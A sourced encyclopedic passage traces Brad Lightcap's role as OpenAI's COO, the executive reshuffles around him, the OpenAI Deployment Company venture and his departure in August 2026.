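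Lightcap had worked since 2022 on business strategy, which is the choice of what to sell, to whom and at what price. BNN Bloomberg reported that the key partnerships included those with Microsoft and Apple. Apple had built ChatGPT into its Siri assistant. "Operational excellence" is management jargon for doing routine work quickly, cheaply and reliably, so it adds little to "day-to-day operations".

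Infrastructure is the least clear of Lightcap's duties. At an AI company the word usually means data centres and the chips inside them, but Altman wrote six weeks later that OpenAI's computing teams would "continue to report directly to me". By August 2025 Brockman was overseeing Stargate, the company's largest data centre project. Lightcap therefore does not seem to have been in charge of building data centres. He may have handled contracts with suppliers, or the systems that served paying customers.

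Altman remained chief executive but gave up much of the daily running of the business. He wanted to spend more time on research and products, according to BNN Bloomberg, and OpenAI did not plan to replace Murati, who had left as chief technology officer. Mark Chen became chief research officer, responsible for scientific progress and for advancing "capability and safety", while Lightcap was in charge of selling the models. Julia Villagra became chief people officer, which gave human resources, one of Lightcap's old departments, its own senior executive.

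In *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap*, published the day after the announcement, Nusca (2025) asked whether Lightcap could become OpenAI's next chief executive. He called the new duties "CEO stuff" and pointed out that technology founders often rely on a deputy to run the business, as Bill Gates relied on Steve Ballmer, Steve Jobs on Tim Cook and Mark Zuckerberg on Sheryl Sandberg. Ballmer and Cook later became chief executives, but Sandberg did not. Nusca offered no evidence that OpenAI planned to make Lightcap chief executive.

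### Fidji Simo

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that Fidji Simo would join later that year as "CEO of Applications". She ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. Altman told staff that Applications would bring together existing business and operational teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". That is close to a definition of deployment, which he had put Lightcap in charge of in March. *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Simo's division would also build and market OpenAI's products.

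Altman did not mention Lightcap in the announcement, but a source told Bloomberg that Lightcap, Friar and Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, would report to Simo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025). The reporting lines were not final when she started work in August. In its newsletter *The power shift inside OpenAI*, The Verge expected her to oversee Lightcap and most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees, and predicted that the team would be hard to manage, partly because Lightcap was close to Altman.

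As COO, Lightcap almost certainly reported to Simo, at least towards the end. The best evidence is the memo in which she announced his move to special projects in April 2026. She listed the move among changes in her own organisation, and wrote that he would report to Altman in his new role and that the executive taking over his old duties would report to her. Forlini writes that he "still" reported to Altman after the move, which could suggest that he had never stopped, but the memo is better evidence because Simo wrote it herself.

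Simo's appointment also weakened Nusca's case. Kahn cites a report in The Information that Altman had told people he did not want to run all of OpenAI for much longer. If so, OpenAI might indeed have needed a new chief executive, but Simo was now the more obvious candidate. She had led Instacart when it went public, and OpenAI was moving towards doing the same.

### Denise Dresser and Barret Zoph

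On 9 December 2025, OpenAI appointed Denise Dresser, the head of the workplace messaging company Slack, as chief revenue officer (OpenAI, 2025). She took charge of customer success and of revenue strategy for business customers. She was to report to Lightcap, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Poaches Slack CEO for Revenue Chief Role* (2025). The appointment gave him an experienced deputy but made her directly responsible for much of the sales organisation he had built. The welcoming quotation in OpenAI's announcement came from Simo, not Lightcap.

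Lightcap was still speaking publicly about products for businesses. On the day of Dresser's appointment, he told a Fortune conference in San Francisco that OpenAI sold ChatGPT for employees and an API for developers but lacked products in between (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). He meant tools that employees could direct and that also had deep access to their company's systems, such as a coding assistant that can draw on all of the company's software. Altman had just declared a "code red", telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and Lightcap said this was "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things".

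Lightcap seems to have lost responsibility for business products soon afterwards. In an undated article on the website Aigazine, Peter Smith reports that OpenAI put Barret Zoph in charge of its enterprise push, and that Lightcap stepped back from running enterprise product and engineering day to day. OpenAI also appointed separate general managers for ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its advertising business.

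This is a weak source, but other reporting supports part of it. Forlini describes Zoph as head of enterprise sales and says he returned to OpenAI in early 2026, then left in June after five months. That would put the change in about January. It is less clear how Zoph divided the work with Dresser, who was also responsible for sales to businesses, or how long Lightcap had run enterprise engineering. Altman did not list enterprise engineering among Lightcap's duties in March 2025.

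### The memo of 3 April 2026

Simo, whose title had by then changed to CEO of AGI deployment, announced Lightcap's move in a memo to staff, which *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026) reproduces in full. She wrote that "Brad has decided" to take a role in special projects, and that he had been the company's "go-to for complex deals and investments".

Dresser took over most of Lightcap's duties, including all the commercial teams, and remained chief revenue officer. The strategy organisation under Jason Kwon took over OpenAI's work with governments and OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help countries build data centres that the company had launched in the week of Simo's appointment. Lightcap kept the large deals, and Simo did not name a new COO.

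In the same memo, Simo announced that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. During her leave, Brockman took over her product duties, while Kwon, Friar and Dresser shared her business duties. Dresser was then covering for two senior executives at once.

Lightcap's "special projects" role included at least one substantial project, though the title can be a polite one for an executive who no longer has a real job. One of his main tasks would be overseeing a joint venture with private equity firms that already had a reported value of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026).

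### The Deployment Company

OpenAI launched this venture on 11 May as the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo (OpenAI, 2026). It sends staff called "forward deployed engineers" to work inside client organisations. They first study where AI would be most valuable to the client, and then agree with its managers on a few processes to rebuild. Next, they design, test and install systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and software. The data analysis company Palantir has long worked in a similar way.

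To staff the venture, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 such engineers and specialists, whose clients included the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. The purchase still needed regulatory approval when DeployCo launched.

Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators joined OpenAI as partners. The private equity firm TPG led the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company also invested. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) suggested that the consultancies might be paying for a close look at OpenAI's plans or helping to fund a competitor.

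Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and sell them a few years later. While they own a company, they can press its managers to adopt a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports that the private equity firms involved agreed to open their companies to DeployCo as customers. DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, according to OpenAI, so a few agreements could bring in as many potential customers as a sales team might take years to approach.

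The partners put in about $4 billion, valuing the venture at $10 billion before their investment and $14 billion after it. OpenAI contributed $500 million, with an option to add another $1 billion, and kept control through shares with extra votes, The Next Web reported.

In an unusual arrangement, OpenAI guaranteed the private equity firms a return of 17.5 percent a year for five years, and in exchange they accepted a limit on their profits. On $4 billion, the guarantee would come to $700 million a year, or more if the return compounds. If DeployCo earned less, OpenAI would have to make up the difference. OpenAI did not mention the guarantee in its launch announcement.

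In 2019 OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns, but it had warned them that they could lose everything. The DeployCo guarantee moved much of that risk from the investors to OpenAI. The Next Web argued that OpenAI had also given away too much of the profit if the venture does very well. This is less convincing, because the cap on investors' profits should leave any excess to OpenAI. A more serious worry is that the private equity firms' companies may not adopt the technology quickly enough to cover the guarantee, since large software projects at such companies have had mixed results.

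Lightcap's own contribution is harder to establish. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* says he was to lead the venture's push to sell software, and The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* says his "fingerprints" are on it. Neither describes anything he negotiated. The venture's reported value was $10 billion both when he changed jobs in April and at the launch, so the main terms were probably taking shape while he was still COO. As the company's chief dealmaker, he very likely worked on them, but OpenAI's launch announcement does not credit him or anyone else with the deal.

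The Next Web also credits him with helping to bring io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, into OpenAI. The only evidence it gives is that he publicly welcomed the io team in 2025.

### The announcement of August 2026

Lightcap announced his departure on 11 August 2026, three months after DeployCo's launch, in a post on X and a message to staff. He wrote that advances in AI would confront the world with several new and important matters that it had to handle well. According to Forlini, he had been thinking for several months about problems that might "stand in the way" of OpenAI's goal of creating AGI. He wanted to help from "a different vantage point". He said he believed in OpenAI "more than ever" and did not mention any disagreement.

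Money may have affected the timing. The day before, OpenAI had finished buying $7 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web. Forlini thought it likely that Lightcap had profited, though nobody has reported whether he sold any shares. OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June to go public. The Next Web found it odd for an executive to leave at such a time, but departing employees can usually keep the shares they have already earned.

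Altman replied publicly to the news on X, although early reports also made him appear to have ignored it. Forlini wrote on the afternoon of the announcement that Altman had not commented, and The Next Web called the lack of a widely reported statement unusual. 王, whose article appeared about nine hours after Forlini's, quotes the reply in Chinese. In it, Altman thanked Lightcap for everything he had done, said OpenAI could not have got this far without him and looked forward to working with him again.

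Many other executives left around the same time. In April, Weil announced his departure, as did Bill Peebles, who led the video app Sora, and Srinivas Narayanan, who led technology for business products. Zoph left in June. Simo gave up her full-time job in July because of her health and became an adviser. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left soon afterwards. Dresser's departure became public on 13 August, two days after Lightcap's announcement and four months after she had taken over most of his duties. Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity company Wiz, replaced her, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

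### An orderly exit or a loss of standing

OpenAI presented Lightcap's departure as orderly. Ticong (2026) reports in *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years* that the company told Reuters he had already moved away from managing large teams and that it did not expect his exit to affect them. She adds that no credible report has linked the April reorganisation to his decision to leave. Simo's wording in April, his direct line to Altman afterwards and Altman's friendly reply fit this account. But most of this evidence comes from OpenAI or its executives, who had good reason to be polite just before a flotation.

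An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* said people viewed the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios thought strategy explained the changes better than the usual turnover at AI companies. Brockman was taking more control of the business and choosing his own team to overtake Anthropic in sales to companies. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) also reported a perception that OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic, which was thought to lead in adoption by businesses. Lightcap had been the senior executive responsible for sales to businesses until April.

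This does not prove that he performed badly, because the source was describing a group of departures and did not single out Lightcap in the published remark. Sales figures don't prove it either way. OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers rose 32 percent in July 2026 alone, three months after he handed over the sales teams, but better products or his earlier work could have contributed as much to that growth as his successor did. Dresser lost her place in the new leadership despite the growth, which suggests that Brockman's plans mattered at least as much as anyone's results.

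The changes in Lightcap's duties are better evidence that he lost standing than his departure from the COO post. Within about a year of his promotion, OpenAI had placed Simo above him, Zoph had reportedly taken over enterprise products, and Dresser had taken most of his remaining duties. It is less certain that OpenAI forced him out as COO. Simo wrote that Lightcap had decided to move, while Axios later wrote that OpenAI "moved" him. Both accounts could be true, since he may have chosen to leave the post because it was shrinking.

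Lightcap promised to share more about his plans "soon". News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention a new venture or another post. In August he said he was "not going far", and Forlini thought it would be a major shock if he joined a rival laboratory. She suggested his new work might concern politics, infrastructure or public adoption of AI, but he had not confirmed any of these.
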